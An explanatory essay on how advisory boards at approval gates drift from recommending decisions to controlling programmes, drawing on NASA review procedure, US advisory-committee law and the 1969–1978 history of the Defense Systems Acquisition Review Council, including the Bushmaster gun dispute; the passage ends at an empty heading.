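# How advisory boards at programme approval gates come to run the programmes they review

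## What an approval gate is, and where advice ends and control begins

An approval gate, or milestone, is a point that a programme may not pass without a recorded decision to proceed. Governments use gates in programmes for weapons, spacecraft, reactors and large public works. AI companies now use them before some training runs (the computation that produces a model from data) and before deployment (putting a trained model to use inside or outside the company). At a typical gate, an advisory board of experts or senior officials reviews the programme and recommends a decision but cannot make it. One official, the decision authority, makes the decision and may approve, delay or stop the work. Between gates, a programme manager carries out the work.

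Advisory boards have repeatedly moved from recommending gate decisions to choosing designs, suppliers, tests and schedules. This is called drift when it happens gradually and without a change to the board's charter. The best-documented case is the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council (the Council), which the US Department of Defense created in 1969. Recognising drift requires knowing where a board's proper job ends, which is less clear than most charters suggest.

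### Why sponsors approve programmes in stages

The sponsor of a new aircraft or spacecraft has to commit money before anyone knows whether it will work. Design and testing usually cost much less than construction, so the sponsor can pay for those first and review the results before deciding whether to build.

Suppose that design and testing cost 100, construction costs 900, a working system is worth 1,500, and the design has an even chance of working. A sponsor who commits to everything at the start spends 1,000 for an expected return of 750, an expected loss of 250. With a gate after testing, the sponsor always pays the 100 but builds only a design that works, so the expected gain is −100 + ½ × (1,500 − 900) = 200. The improvement comes entirely from the half of cases in which the decision authority refuses to build a design that failed. If the authority approves everything, the sponsor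 again expects to lose 250, however thorough the review.

The expected gain also depends on the quality of the evidence. If the tests wrongly pass one bad design in three, the gain falls from 200 to 50. A board therefore nearly always has a defensible reason to ask for one more test, but the costs of that test and the delay reduce the same gain.

### One gate, step by step

NASA publishes its procedure in unusual detail. Its 2007 rules introduced "key decision points", each with a named decision authority, and NASA (2013) described these points as gates. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) describes the work of the standing review board, an independent panel that normally follows a project from early design until it is ready to operate. The agency has since changed some reporting lines at the top, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* reports, so the arrangements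 described here are those of 2023. Every step of the procedure can be seen at the gate between preliminary design and full development.

Agency-wide rules set the entry criteria, meaning how mature the designs, plans and estimates must be before a review can take place. About 30 to 90 days before the main meeting, the board's chair checks with the programme manager that the documents will be ready, but does not yet judge their content. If the two disagree about readiness, the decision authority settles whether the review goes ahead.

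The manager's team assembles the evidence file, which includes the list of risks, the master schedule, staffing plans, and the cost estimate with the reasoning behind it. Board members can look at working data 100 days before the meeting. They receive a first formal delivery 60 days before the meeting and the final versions 20 days before.

Next, analysts working for the board independently assess the project's cost and schedule. At this gate, the team of any project above $250 million must also calculate a joint confidence level, which is the probability that the project will finish both within its budget and by its planned date. The board tests that figure by putting its own inputs into the calculation. If a plan has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its budget and an 80 per cent chance of meeting its date, its joint level may be anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent, depending on how often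 overruns and delays occur together.

At the board meeting, which NASA calls the site review, the project's leaders present topic by topic and board members question them. A member who thinks a concern has not been properly answered can file a request for action, which the project team must track and answer in writing. The board then rates the project green, yellow or red on six criteria, including technical approach, cost and schedule, and risk management.

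The board recommends either moving the project forward or holding it in its current phase. It may also recommend a pass with qualifications, and it proposes a remedy for each issue or concern it raises. The chair sends senior officials a one-page summary within 48 hours. The manager and the chair then appear before councils of senior managers, where the manager responds to the findings. The last council adds its own recommendation.

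Finally, the decision authority decides and signs a decision memorandum. Under NASA's programme rules (NASA, 2024), approval at this gate commits the decision authority to a cost plan that runs through the years of development. The memorandum also records agreed limits on cost, schedule and other matters, called thresholds. While the programme stays within them, the manager is free to act without returning for approval. If it breaks one, the decision authority may order a special review, which is a board review outside the scheduled gates.

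### Advising, deciding and running the work

This procedure divides three powers among different people. The board advises, the decision authority decides at the gate, and the manager has operational control, which means deciding how people do the work: designs, suppliers, tests, staffing and schedules. Under NASA's handbook, board members "do not impose requirements on, make decisions for, or direct" the project.

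A board's advice becomes control when the manager is no longer free to decline it, whatever its subject. NASA encourages its boards to suggest requirements or tests that a project could drop, other ways of testing, and stronger protection against risks. These suggestions all concern how a project meets its goals, but they are still advice as long as the manager can decline them.

NASA's request for action is close to the line between advice and control. The member who wrote the request must endorse the project's answer before the project can close the request. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up through the levels of management until someone resolves it. The member cannot order any work but can keep the request open, and a manager with a schedule to meet may find it quicker to run the extra test than to argue.

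### The line in US law

Congress wrote a version of this boundary into law in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). Agencies must use advisory committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or a presidential directive provides otherwise. Only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about a committee's advice. Some of the procedural rules also make it harder for a committee to move from advice to control. A committee cannot meet without a federal officer's prior approval, and an officer must attend, with the power to adjourn the meeting. Most committees lapse after two years unless someone renews them.

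The legal test is who makes the decision, whatever the advice is about. A committee may recommend a particular supplier, as long as an officer makes the choice. An officer who signs every recommendation unread also seems to satisfy the wording, so a committee could end up running a programme in practice without an obvious breach.

Committees with primarily operational functions fall outside the Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) defines operational functions as those that a statute or presidential directive specifically authorises, "such as making or implementing Government decisions or policy", so a committee cannot qualify for the exemption just by acting operationally. The exemption includes a warning that an operational committee may fall under the Act if it becomes primarily advisory, but no matching warning about an advisory committee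 that becomes operational, which is the direction in which boards drift. Guidance attached to an earlier version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *41 C.F.R. Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 102–3*, came closer to addressing this drift. Under it, people outside the federal government could not be given or assume federal decisions or operations without authority from Congress or the President.

None of this applies to a board made up entirely of government staff. Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress, that the Act generally covers only committees with at least one member who is not a federal employee or official. Many internal boards, including the Council, therefore fall outside it. The Act did not require anyone to approve the Council's agendas or to consider every two years whether it should continue. Such a board depended on its own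 charter, and on senior officials' willingness to enforce it, to keep it to its role.

### Three sentences about an engine

Suppose a board is reviewing a new jet engine before the production gate. The engine has run for 90 hours on a test stand, and the members worry that its turbine blades will wear out early. The chair might say any of three things to the manager.

A board that tells a manager to return when the engine has run 150 hours is advising a delay and naming the evidence that would change its mind. This is advice only if the question reaches the decision authority, who can accept the delay or overrule the board and approve production immediately. If the manager goes ahead and runs the engine, and no official ever signs a delay, the board has made the gate decision itself.

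The instruction "Use the other supplier's engine" is operational control, at least if the manager has to obey it. It specifies the means but not the result. A manager who had a fix for the blades can no longer try it, but is still responsible for how the aircraft performs.

"Proceed only if it runs 150 hours" is much harder to classify. It is a conditional approval in form, which means permission tied to an instruction that the programme must carry out. It is a gate decision if it comes from the decision authority, and advice to make one if it comes from the board. The difficulty is that "150 hours" describes both a result (the engine lasts) and a means (this test, at this length). The manager might prove the blades another way, perhaps by running three engines for 50 hours each under harsher conditions. If that proof would count, the sentence sets a threshold and the manager still runs the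 test programme, but if only the 150-hour run will do, somebody else has designed part of it.

It also matters who judges the outcome. Suppose the engine stops at 140 hours because a pump on the test stand fails. The decision authority should rule on whether the run counts. If the board rules instead, it gains a veto between gates, even though the wording of the condition hasn't changed. A single condition like this limits the manager only a little, but forty of them at one gate could leave the manager with very few choices.

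### Signs of drift

Outsiders can often see from records when a board met, what it asked for and what the official then signed, but they rarely know what a manager felt free to refuse. Drift from advice to control leaves three signs in these records. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so one instance proves little.

**Reviews outside the scheduled gates.** A board that meets only at gates has few chances to direct the work, and each special review gives it another. NASA keeps its boards mostly inactive between gates, and members need the manager's approval to observe a project's internal reviews. But programmes do run into trouble between gates, and NASA's ordinary grounds for a special review include long gaps between reviews, unexpected changes to the agreed plan, worsening cost trends and difficulty with a new technology. The system is working as intended when a decision authority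 orders a review after a programme breaks a threshold, but a board that calls one on its own initiative when no threshold has been broken needs a stronger justification.

A board may be moving from advice to control when it tells a manager how to achieve a result instead of what result to achieve. "Take 200 kilograms off the wing" lets the manager choose the method, while "make the wing from titanium" does not. Sometimes reviewers specify a method because nobody can observe the result in time. A sponsor cannot wait to see a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights, so reviewers ask for the particular inspection or backup system that prevented it elsewhere. Managers also ask boards for technical help, and a written record may not show whether the board was answering a question or giving an order. The best evidence is a case in which a manager met the board's concern another way. If that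 happens occasionally without penalty, the instructions were probably advice.

When a decision authority never departs from the board's advice, the official keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority, the effective control over what is decided, may have passed to the board. Long runs of agreement can also arise by chance. An official who independently rejects one recommendation in ten has about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing 20 times in a row, and about half of one per cent of agreeing 50 times in a row. A Council-style board that reviews a few large programmes a year takes a long time to reach 50 decisions. Agreement may also come from work done before the meeting. At NASA, the project sees the findings early and can answer them, and the chair revises the briefing as it passes through the councils, so the two sides may have settled most disputes by the time the decision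 authority hears the case. The board may also be anticipating what the official wants, in which case the official is influencing the board. Successive drafts of a recommendation, where they survive, can show who gave way to whom.

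## The defence review council as designed, 1964 to 1971

The Council replaced two earlier approval gates, both of which came before full development. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, introduced the first in February 1964 through Directive 3200.9. The Army, Navy and Air Force (the services) propose major weapons and run the programmes. The directive required them to get approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian headquarters that oversees them, before starting full development of a major weapon.

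### Two gates and one contract

A revision in July 1965 added the second gate. McNicol (2018) describes how both worked in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. To pass the first, a service had to meet six prerequisites, including available technology, defined performance requirements and credible estimates of cost and schedule. After approval, competing companies, usually two or more, had up to six months to write detailed bids. At the second and final gate, the Secretary allowed the service to choose a winner and sign the contract. The department's comptroller enforced both decisions by withholding money for any phase a service was not authorised to enter.

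The gates stopped there because McNamara wanted the services to use total package procurement. Under this kind of contract, a company agreed a fixed price for both development and production, and often for some of the maintenance, before it had developed anything. McNamara wanted to preserve competition, because a company that had won only the development work would face few or no rivals when it came to price production. The fixed price was also meant to protect the government if development went badly, since the company would bear the extra cost. With production already under contract, there would have been little left to decide at a later gate.

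*Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox, 2011) gives two reasons why the protection failed. The services kept making or allowing changes to what they had ordered, which obscured who was responsible for the extra cost. They also did not enforce most of the fixed prices, because switching contractors would have delayed the weapon. The C-5A transport, the F-111 fighter-bomber and the F-14A fighter all ran far over cost. David Packard, who inherited the problem as deputy secretary, later wrote that by accepting unrealistic bids the department had implicitly agreed either to let companies go bankrupt or to cover their losses some other way.

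The evidence at the gates was also weak. The Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, an outside group that studied the department in 1969 and 1970, called the prerequisites "largely idealistic". It found that companies had based their bids on paper studies and then discovered the technology was not ready. Eugene Fubini, who had written the directive, admitted in June 1969 that he had put too much emphasis on defining the contract and too little on the work before it.

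Fox dates the end of total package procurement to 1966, but McNicol doubts this, with good reason. In McNicol's data, four of the 16 programmes that entered development between the financial years 1965 and 1969 used such contracts, as did three more from the early 1970s. Packard was therefore probably dealing with a practice still in use when he designed the Council.

### A board to judge readiness

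Packard, a co-founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, became deputy secretary in January 1969. Melvin Laird, the new Secretary, gave him a free hand over research, development and procurement. *The Laird-Packard Way* (Fredrickson, 2020) reports that by May Packard had named three faults in the department's programmes: designs were too complex, production overlapped too much with development, and management was poor. By poor management he meant that programme managers changed jobs too often and lacked the authority to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another.

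Packard created the Council in a memorandum of 30 May 1969. Earlier that month, two of his assistant secretaries, Robert Moot and Barry Shillito, had exchanged proposals for a similar body. Under its charter, the Council was to advise on the "status and readiness of each major system to proceed to the next phase". Its members were the director of defense research and engineering and the assistant secretaries responsible for logistics, finance and systems analysis. All four worked in OSD, so the services had no seat on the board to which they presented their programmes.

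The Council reviewed each programme at three milestones, and the last of them separated production from development.

| Before the programme could begin | McNamara's gates, from 1965 | Packard's gates, from 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Work to prove key technologies | None | First milestone |
| Full-scale development | Two: one to define the contract, one to award it | Second milestone |
| Production | None, because the contract already covered it | Third milestone |

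The department could now see test results before it committed money to production, an approach Packard called "fly before you buy". McNicol associates the 1969 reforms with lower cost growth and argues that historians have overstated how much power the reforms returned to the services. Packard kept McNamara's basic arrangement of gates, staff reviews and a decision at the top, and added a gate at each end of development.

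Sources disagree about who made the decision. In *The Defense Systems Acquisition and Review Council*, Sidney (1976) writes that the Secretary chose to "proceed, modify, or cancel", relying partly on the Council's recommendation. McNicol instead names the Council's chairs as the decision authorities, which would mean that the official leading the review also made the decision. The research director chaired the first two milestones and the assistant secretary for logistics chaired the third. The directive that Packard signed in 1971 supports Sidney's version. Even so, the Secretary could use "modify" to return a programme with changes attached, and the Council was the natural place to draft them.

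Fox reports that Packard thought of the Council as a temporary, ad hoc advisory group. The evidence is a 1987 interview with Packard, after years of complaints that the Council had become too directive, so hindsight may have coloured his account. But it fits what he did at the time. He treated the Council as a partial first step and spent the next two years writing rules for what happened between its meetings.

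### Management by thresholds

Those rules depended on the Development Concept Paper, which the research director's office had introduced in 1968 and Packard made the standard for every review. In at most twenty pages, the paper set out why a weapon was needed, how the service planned to develop it, what the main risks were, and what it should cost and achieve. It also gave thresholds for cost, schedule and performance, which OSD had to approve. Laird described it to the Senate as a contract between the Secretary and the service, or the service's programme manager.

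Panel A of the Industry Advisory Council, a group of business executives drawn largely from defence contractors, gave the clearest statement of how OSD should use thresholds. It presented its first findings in mid-June 1969, two weeks after Packard had created the Council. The panel blamed weak programme management partly on senior officials' meddling in the details of development and production, and criticised the services for rushing weapons into production with major problems unsolved. It recommended that OSD approve a programme's objectives and thresholds and then stand back, and that the department cut the number of reviews and reviewers. But it also wanted OSD to be able to check the services' cost estimates, which would take more analysts and more questions. Contractors had an obvious interest in less supervision, and the panel did not propose stronger incentives for them to control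 costs.

Officials inside OSD reached the same view of their role. John Foster, the research director, told Packard in July 1969 that OSD should manage major programmes only by thresholds. Even that wording worried Shillito, the assistant secretary for logistics, who asked Foster on 22 July to avoid the phrase "OSD management" and urged that "there not be any inference that OSD manages any programs". He saw OSD's job as monitoring, approving, setting parameters and making policy. The Council's own members were therefore clear about the boundary between advice and control within two months of its creation.

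Suppose the paper for a new aircraft estimates development at $400 million, sets a threshold of $440 million, and requires a range of at least 2,000 miles. A year into development the wing turns out too heavy, and using a lighter alloy would raise the forecast by $30 million, to $430 million. That is still within the threshold, so the manager can order the alloy without asking OSD and mention it in the next quarterly report.

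Six months later the engine fails a test, and the repair adds another $25 million, raising the forecast to $455 million. Under rules that Packard issued in December 1969 and May 1970, the service secretary must report the breach to the research director immediately. The service might ask for a higher cost threshold, or it might propose a cheaper repair that cuts the range to 1,900 miles. The cheaper repair would also need approval, because it would break the performance threshold. Once OSD accepts either change, the service amends the paper and the manager resumes work under the new limits.

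OSD officials can hardly judge a request for another $15 million without asking why the engine failed and what else the service considered. Once they hear the answers, they may well prefer a different repair, even though nothing in this sequence requires them to choose a repair or an alloy.

The manager's freedom also depends on how OSD and the service write the paper. If they had set the cost threshold only 2 per cent above the estimate, at $408 million, the alloy alone would have brought the programme back for review. Adding thresholds also makes a review more likely. If a programme has a one-in-ten chance of breaking each threshold in a given year, and the chances are independent, the probability of a review that year is 27 per cent with three thresholds and 65 per cent with ten. OSD could therefore follow the principle exactly and still review a programme in most years.

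### The services' resistance

Packard needed the services to manage programmes well between milestones, but he doubted that they would. On 31 July 1969 he asked each service secretary to improve cost estimates, define weapons better at the start, identify risks earlier and report on progress. The replies were agreeable but led to little change. The Army said it fully supported his aims but needed no further guidance from him. The Navy reported that it had begun a series of experiments, and the Air Force sent a longer list of improvements it had already made.

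Packard answered with more detailed instructions. A memorandum of 28 May 1970 covered the training and tenure of programme managers, the use of hardware tests, and the types of contract that suited different levels of risk. These were general policies rather than orders to individual programmes, but they concerned how the services should do the work. In August he complained publicly that the services had accepted his recommendations in writing and then, at least twice, done the opposite.

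Packard had little leverage between reviews. Fox, a former assistant secretary of the Army, points out that Packard's staff could enforce good management only by threatening to delay or cancel a programme when it reached the Council. Such a threat is hard to carry out against a weapon the department wants. Senior officers could also expect to outlast OSD officials, who were likely to serve less than three years. Fox concludes that the lack of detailed oversight practically invited the services to carry on as before. Packard, by contrast, wrote in a memorandum of early 1972 that freedom from interference had made the services better managers, but he was preparing material for budget hearings and had reason to present his reforms as a success.

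The first results show that the Council's reviews were more than a formality. By March 1971 it had held 27 reviews of 19 programmes. It approved the service's recommendation in 12 of them and ordered the programme reworked or redirected in the other 15. These totals do not separate orders to return with better test results from orders to change the design, so they cannot show whether the Council was already directing the work.

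### The directive of 1971

On 13 July 1971 Packard signed directive 5000.1, which turned his memoranda into a permanent rule. The six-page directive applied to programmes expected to cost more than $50 million to develop or $200 million to produce, and to others of urgent national importance. The services would identify what they needed, develop and produce it, and choose the contractors. A single manager would run each programme, with as few reporting demands as possible. OSD would approve the concept paper and monitor progress against it, and the Secretary, advised by the Council, would make the decision at each milestone.

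Under the 1969 charter, the Council reviewed whether a weapon was ready for its next phase. The directive added a second question for each stage, which was whether the department still needed the weapon, given the threat, the alternatives, the likely costs and the overall strategy. It said the reasons for each weapon "shall be challenged throughout the acquisition process". A Secretary should be able to stop a weapon that has lost its purpose, and a gate is a sensible place to do it. But although a service can settle a question about readiness with a test result, a reviewer can reopen the question of need at any time and ask for another study of the alternatives.

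Several features of the finished design should have kept the Council to its advisory role. It was to review each programme at three scheduled points, with a written standard to apply at each. The Secretary still made the decision, and the services still chose the suppliers. The twenty-page limit on the concept paper restricted how much detail OSD could fix in advance, although the Blue Ribbon panel complained that such short papers hid disagreements among their contributors.

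Other limits existed only in Packard's intentions. He may have meant the Council to be temporary, but Fox records no expiry date in its charter, and the 1971 directive made its reviews standing procedure, so nobody would have to argue for renewing it. Fox also mentions no cap on the number of staff who could work for it. Each of the four members ran an office, and systems analysis alone had employed more than a hundred professionals under McNamara. The Council was supposed to review each programme three times, but those analysts could prepare questions for it all year.

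The most serious omission was any limit on what the Council could ask for. As Fox describes it, the directive divided responsibilities between OSD and the services but did not restrict the evidence reviewers could demand before calling a programme ready. It gave managers no procedure for declining a request or meeting a concern another way. From May 1970, a manager whose programme was within its thresholds owed OSD only quarterly reports and "informal communications" with its staff, but Packard set no limit on how often the staff could call or what they could request.

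## How the council moved into programme detail, 1972 to 1978

Within five years of Packard's 1971 directive, all three services had complained that OSD was using the Council to manage their programmes. An Army study committee made the charge in 1974. A joint Navy and Marine Corps committee and an Air Force memorandum repeated it in 1975, as did the Acquisition Advisory Group, a panel appointed by the Secretary of Defense. *A Critique of the Performance of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council* (Staats, 1978) weighed these complaints against evidence from nine programmes. Staats was Comptroller General and head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

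### The complaints of 1974 and 1975

The Advisory Group found that the Council had become increasingly involved in details and in the "fine tuning" of major programmes. A review now covered both the decision at the gate and the details of how the service would carry it out. OSD's specialist staffs were therefore helping to decide those details, although the group thought they should only monitor how the services followed policy.

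The Air Force complained that work before and after each Council meeting overloaded programme managers and delayed decisions. The Army and Navy committees also criticised their own organisations. The Army's committee found "decision paralysis" at most levels, from its own equipment commands up to OSD, and blamed "artificial" managers as well as real ones. The Navy's committee wanted OSD and several layers of the Navy to stay within defined areas of responsibility.

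Some of this problem was older than the Council, which Packard created in 1969. In 1972 the Commission on Government Procurement, a federal study group, wrote that people had been documenting excessive layers of management for 15 years, or since about 1957, with only marginal improvement.

None of the four complaints named a particular weapon. The critics relied on interviews and their own experience. Those who had to prepare for reviews had an obvious reason to want fewer of them, but they were also the most likely to notice when advice had turned into an order.

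### Nine programmes and 178 reviews

The auditors chose three weapons from each service, one for each of the Council's three milestones. They read the documents from recent reviews and interviewed OSD officials, staff at service headquarters, and programme managers or their representatives. OSD refused to let them attend Council meetings, saying that outsiders might inhibit discussion of recommendations that were not yet policy. The Council also kept no minutes, so the auditors had to rely on documents and participants' memories.

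Nearly all the service staff the auditors interviewed thought OSD had gone beyond policymaking and demanded too much detail. The documents supported this view mainly for two of the nine programmes. OSD had issued detailed management instructions to the Army's Bushmaster gun programme and, to a lesser extent, its Advanced Scout helicopter programme. The auditors found much less of this in the other seven, which included the F-16 and F-18 fighters. Nine programmes are too few to show how common the practice was. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, two cases in nine would be consistent with a true rate between about 3 and 60 per cent.

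The auditors also counted 178 Council reviews of 92 programmes from 1969 to the end of 1976, including seven of the AWACS radar aircraft and five of the Harpoon missile. Most formal meetings also required other meetings before and after. In the table below, supplemental reviews are mostly early approvals to buy parts that took a long time to make. The last column is calculated from the auditors' counts.

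| Year | Regular milestone reviews | Supplemental reviews | Special reviews | Total | Special share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| 1970 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| 1971 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 16 | 19% |
| 1972 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| 1973 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 8% |
| 1974 | 17 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| 1975 | 14 | 2 | 14 | 30 | 47% |
| 1976 | 18 | 2 | 9 | 29 | 31% |

Special reviews rose from 1 of the Council's 21 reviews in 1970 to 14 of 30 in 1975, then fell to 9 of 29 in 1976. The numbers vary from year to year, but grouping the years still shows a clear increase, from 8 of 85 reviews in 1970 to 1973 to 31 of 87 in 1974 to 1976. The Council held about 19 other reviews a year in both periods, so special reviews account for the whole increase in its workload.

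Staats thought the growth showed that the Council was becoming more involved in managing programmes, but also that more programmes might be in serious trouble. The rules give some support to the second explanation, because they required a special review when a programme broke a threshold or had another serious problem. By 1975 the Council had been approving programmes for six years, so there were probably more thresholds to break.

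Staats also suggested that some special reviews were failed milestone reviews. If a programme was not ready for its milestone, OSD could record the meeting as a special review and postpone the milestone. Between 1974 and 1975 regular reviews fell by three while special reviews rose by six, so this practice might explain half of that year's increase in special reviews. Staats did not list who called each special review or why, so the counts don't show which reviews were required by a broken threshold and which OSD chose to hold.

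### The Bushmaster gun

Bushmaster was a rapid-firing gun for a new armoured vehicle that would carry infantry into battle alongside tanks. Army officials offered it to the auditors as a particularly obvious case of micromanagement. They cited three OSD decisions:

- The Army had to retest a gun it had already rejected.
- It had to test an externally powered gun, which it had rejected as needlessly risky.
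- It had to mount TOW, an anti-tank missile, on the vehicle.

The officials said the two gun tests added unnecessary cost and delay. They had a more basic objection to the missile, which would take up space and force the Army to cut its infantry squad by two men. The Army would then be organising its soldiers to fit a piece of equipment.

OSD had some reason to be impatient. The gun programme began in 1964 and, according to Small Arms Review, attracted designs ranging from a rotary gun to one with two barrels. By 1974 the Army had reportedly completed 17 cost-effectiveness studies without settling on a gun. *From Half Track to Bradley* (Pirnie, 2022) recounts how the Army had also struggled to decide what the vehicle was for. In 1968 one Army command wanted a heavily armed fighting vehicle, another thought that design too large and complex, and the vice chief of staff preferred a vehicle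 mainly for transport. Congress refused to fund the vehicle programme in 1970, and the Army did not order prototypes until 1972.

The two gun tests had very different results. The Army retested the gun it had rejected and discarded it again, so its complaint about wasted time and money was fair in that case.

The externally powered gun did much better. Bruce explains that a self-powered gun uses the by-products of each shot to load and fire the next, while an externally powered gun needs a separate energy source, in this case an electric motor. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Historical Summary* for the 1978 financial year reports that the Army tested one 25-millimetre gun of each type and planned to choose between them in January 1979. Nadel confirms that it eventually adopted the externally powered M242, made by Hughes, for the vehicle, by then named the Bradley. Bruce counts more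 than 10,000 of these guns and a related 30-millimetre model in service. The Army was still buying guns from the same family in 2025, when *How next-generation chain guns will boost US Army MICV capabilities* (Foss, 2025) reported an order for 16 larger ones for a new infantry vehicle.

This outcome badly weakens the Army's claim that the second test was unnecessary. The auditors thought the Army might never have compared the alternatives without OSD's insistence, because it was mainly interested in self-powered guns. But the charge of meddling still stands, because OSD told the Army what to test and involved itself directly in the testing, which was operational control whether or not the gun succeeded. The order did leave the Army free to buy the self-powered gun if it won.

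The missile decision was worded more mildly but left the Army less choice. Pirnie reports that the Council met on 6 March 1975 to consider full development of the vehicle. An OSD analysis office strongly favoured the TOW missile, while the Army staff argued that hunting tanks would distract the vehicle from supporting its infantry. The decision memorandum, issued seven weeks later, required the Army only to consider how it might combine the missile with an automatic cannon. General William DePuy, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, expected terrain and weather in Europe to make the missile's long range useless most of the time. But he realised that the Army could not get the vehicle approved without the missile.

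The smaller squad is harder to blame on OSD alone. TOW required a two-man turret, which reduced the squad from eleven to nine. But the Army had two other reasons to want the larger turret, so it might well have lost the space anyway. It had cancelled a separate scout vehicle and needed this one to do both jobs, and trials with soldiers showed that one man in the turret had too much to do.

Later Army studies supported the missile but did not settle the argument about squad size. A 1976 review recommended adding TOW. A 1978 study found that the vehicle's other anti-tank weapons would not be enough without it, and also recommended returning to the eleven-man squad. In 1980, according to GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Infantry Fighting Vehicle*, the Army was still considering putting more men in each vehicle. Balestrieri, a military commentator, writes that Bradleys destroyed more enemy armour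 than the Army's main tanks did in the 1991 Gulf War. This suggests the vehicle's weapons were effective, but crews in the open desert could see much further than DePuy had expected them to in Europe.

### Where oversight becomes interference

The auditors acknowledged that OSD had been managing Bushmaster in detail, and attributed this mainly to dissatisfaction with the Army's handling of it. Across the nine programmes, OSD seemed to intervene less when a service managed its work more skilfully. Both programmes with detailed instructions belonged to the Army, which fits this explanation but hardly proves it. OSD staff likewise told the auditors that they would have little need to get involved if the services did the job right. But OSD would also be judging whether the services had done it right.

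Staats rejected the idea that OSD should confine itself to policy, and saw no clear line between proper surveillance and interference in daily operations. Council members also had other duties concerning the same weapons. For example, they helped set budgets, and federal law let the research director direct any research that the Secretary thought needed central management. According to the U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Historical Summary* for the 1977 financial year, the director barred the Army from cutting the funds of several programmes without his office's approval. He exercised this detailed control through the budget, not through the Council. A programme manager called by the director's staff might not know which of these powers they were using.

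OSD was acting within the law. The Secretary had almost complete statutory authority over the department, so only the department's own directives assigned daily decisions to the services. An OSD official who ignored that division was breaking a policy that OSD had written and could change.

The auditors leaned towards central control. Staats wanted Council members to scrutinise major programme changes "closely and continuously", which went well beyond Packard's three scheduled reviews. Two months earlier, GAO's *Department Of Defense Consideration Of West Germany's Leopard As The Army's New* (1977) had called for greater OSD involvement in the Army's evaluation of the German tank. The auditors' criticisms of OSD, especially of its paperwork, are more convincing because the auditors wanted OSD to stay in charge.

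The Council could also stay out of programme detail. In January 1978 it recommended a "hands-off" plan for a new Army air-defence gun. Two companies would each develop a prototype for 29 months, and a three-month test would follow. The deputy secretary approved the plan the next day.

### Programmes without signed papers

Under Packard's rules, a manager was free to act within the thresholds in the programme's concept paper. That freedom depended on having an approved paper, but by the mid-1970s many programmes went for long periods without one.

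Every Council member had to sign the paper, now called the Decision Coordinating Paper. Some kept it so long that its figures went out of date and the next member was reluctant to sign. The staff then updated it and started again. Officials took years to sign the paper for the Air Force's A-10 attack aircraft. Another project had no signed paper for more than five years, partly because a member's staff lost the signature copy for several months.

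The department also had no regular way to include a minority opinion in a paper. Officials told the auditors that some papers therefore went unsigned, because members either approved the whole document or withheld their signatures. This gave each member something close to a veto. Service staff complained that some officials used their positions to force a "pet theory" on a programme, and a manager who needed a signature would have found such a demand hard to refuse.

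Decision memoranda, which the Secretary or deputy secretary signed after each review, replaced the coordinating paper as the programme's working instructions. Staats called the memorandum a "crutch" for poor administrative discipline. It gave the official's latest decision, but without an up-to-date coordinating paper, a manager could not be sure which choices were still his own.

Managers also spent a great deal of time preparing for reviews. One project official claimed to have given about 70 briefings to offices in his own service, other services and OSD. Navy staff were especially critical of the number of briefings the Navy itself required.

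Senior officials often left before a programme finished. From 1969 to January 1977, the OSD officials most involved stayed in post for an average of 28 months, and their service counterparts for about 24. Many programmes took 8 to 12 years, so a ten-year programme might outlast four holders of the same OSD post, and each new official had to reconstruct earlier decisions from unsigned papers. One defence official said an appointee could take six months to master the job. At the pace of the mid-1970s, the Council would have held about 15 reviews in that time.

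### Delegation and an earlier gate

In January 1977 the department changed how many reviews the Council held and when oversight began. It let each service hold its own first-milestone review for most weapons that only that service would use. The Council still reviewed nuclear, strategic, multinational, intelligence and communications systems. OSD staff could attend a service's review only by invitation, although OSD's cost and testing experts would send written advice.

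The service secretary then sent a recommendation and a signed paper to the Secretary of Defense, who still made the decision. If OSD saw major unresolved issues, it could call a Council meeting, ask for more information or reject the recommendation. Delegation therefore gave the Council fewer opportunities to intervene.

OSD expected the change to cut the Council's workload by about 40 per cent, or about 12 of the 29 reviews held in 1976, which seems a lot to save at one milestone. In October 1977 William Perry, then research director and chair of the Council, made a more modest claim: 40 per cent of major programmes would have a service review at the first milestone. The auditors accepted delegation on condition that OSD could gather its own data, send staff to every service review and keep the final decision.

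At the same time, the department added a new gate, milestone 0, before the other three. A service had to convince the Secretary that it needed a new or better capability before exploring possible weapons. The Council did not normally meet at milestone 0. The new gate followed a 1976 White House budget circular under which, Sidney explains, agencies were to base new systems on their missions instead of on technical specifications.

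Staats supported the new gate because programmes become harder to stop as careers come to depend on them. He cited the Navy's Condor missile. Department officials had questioned its usefulness for some time, but the Council did not recommend stopping it, and Congress eventually ended it. The Council apparently could be too reluctant to stop one programme even while it was too involved in the details of another.

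OSD did not approve the first statement of need at Milestone 0 until 13 January 1978, a year after creating the gate. The statement covered light, medium and heavy anti-tank weapons for infantry, but the Army had begun full development of its light weapon, the Viper, in 1976, so in that case the approval confirmed a choice the Army had already made. Staats called the reform only a half step because the statements of need did not seem to include the cost, schedule and level of capability intended for the mission. He also criticised OSD and the services for still not having agreed on a common list of missions.

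Acquisition Talk's *The backlash to Packard's rapid acquisition and reform* is less favourable. It argues that the circular and milestone 0 effectively ended Packard's programme of quick, inexpensive prototypes, and that the division between policy at the top and administration below was always a myth. The blog post gives no timing data to support the first claim. Bushmaster lends support to the second, because OSD could not judge the Army's choice of gun without examining how the Army tested it.

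### Minutes and dissent

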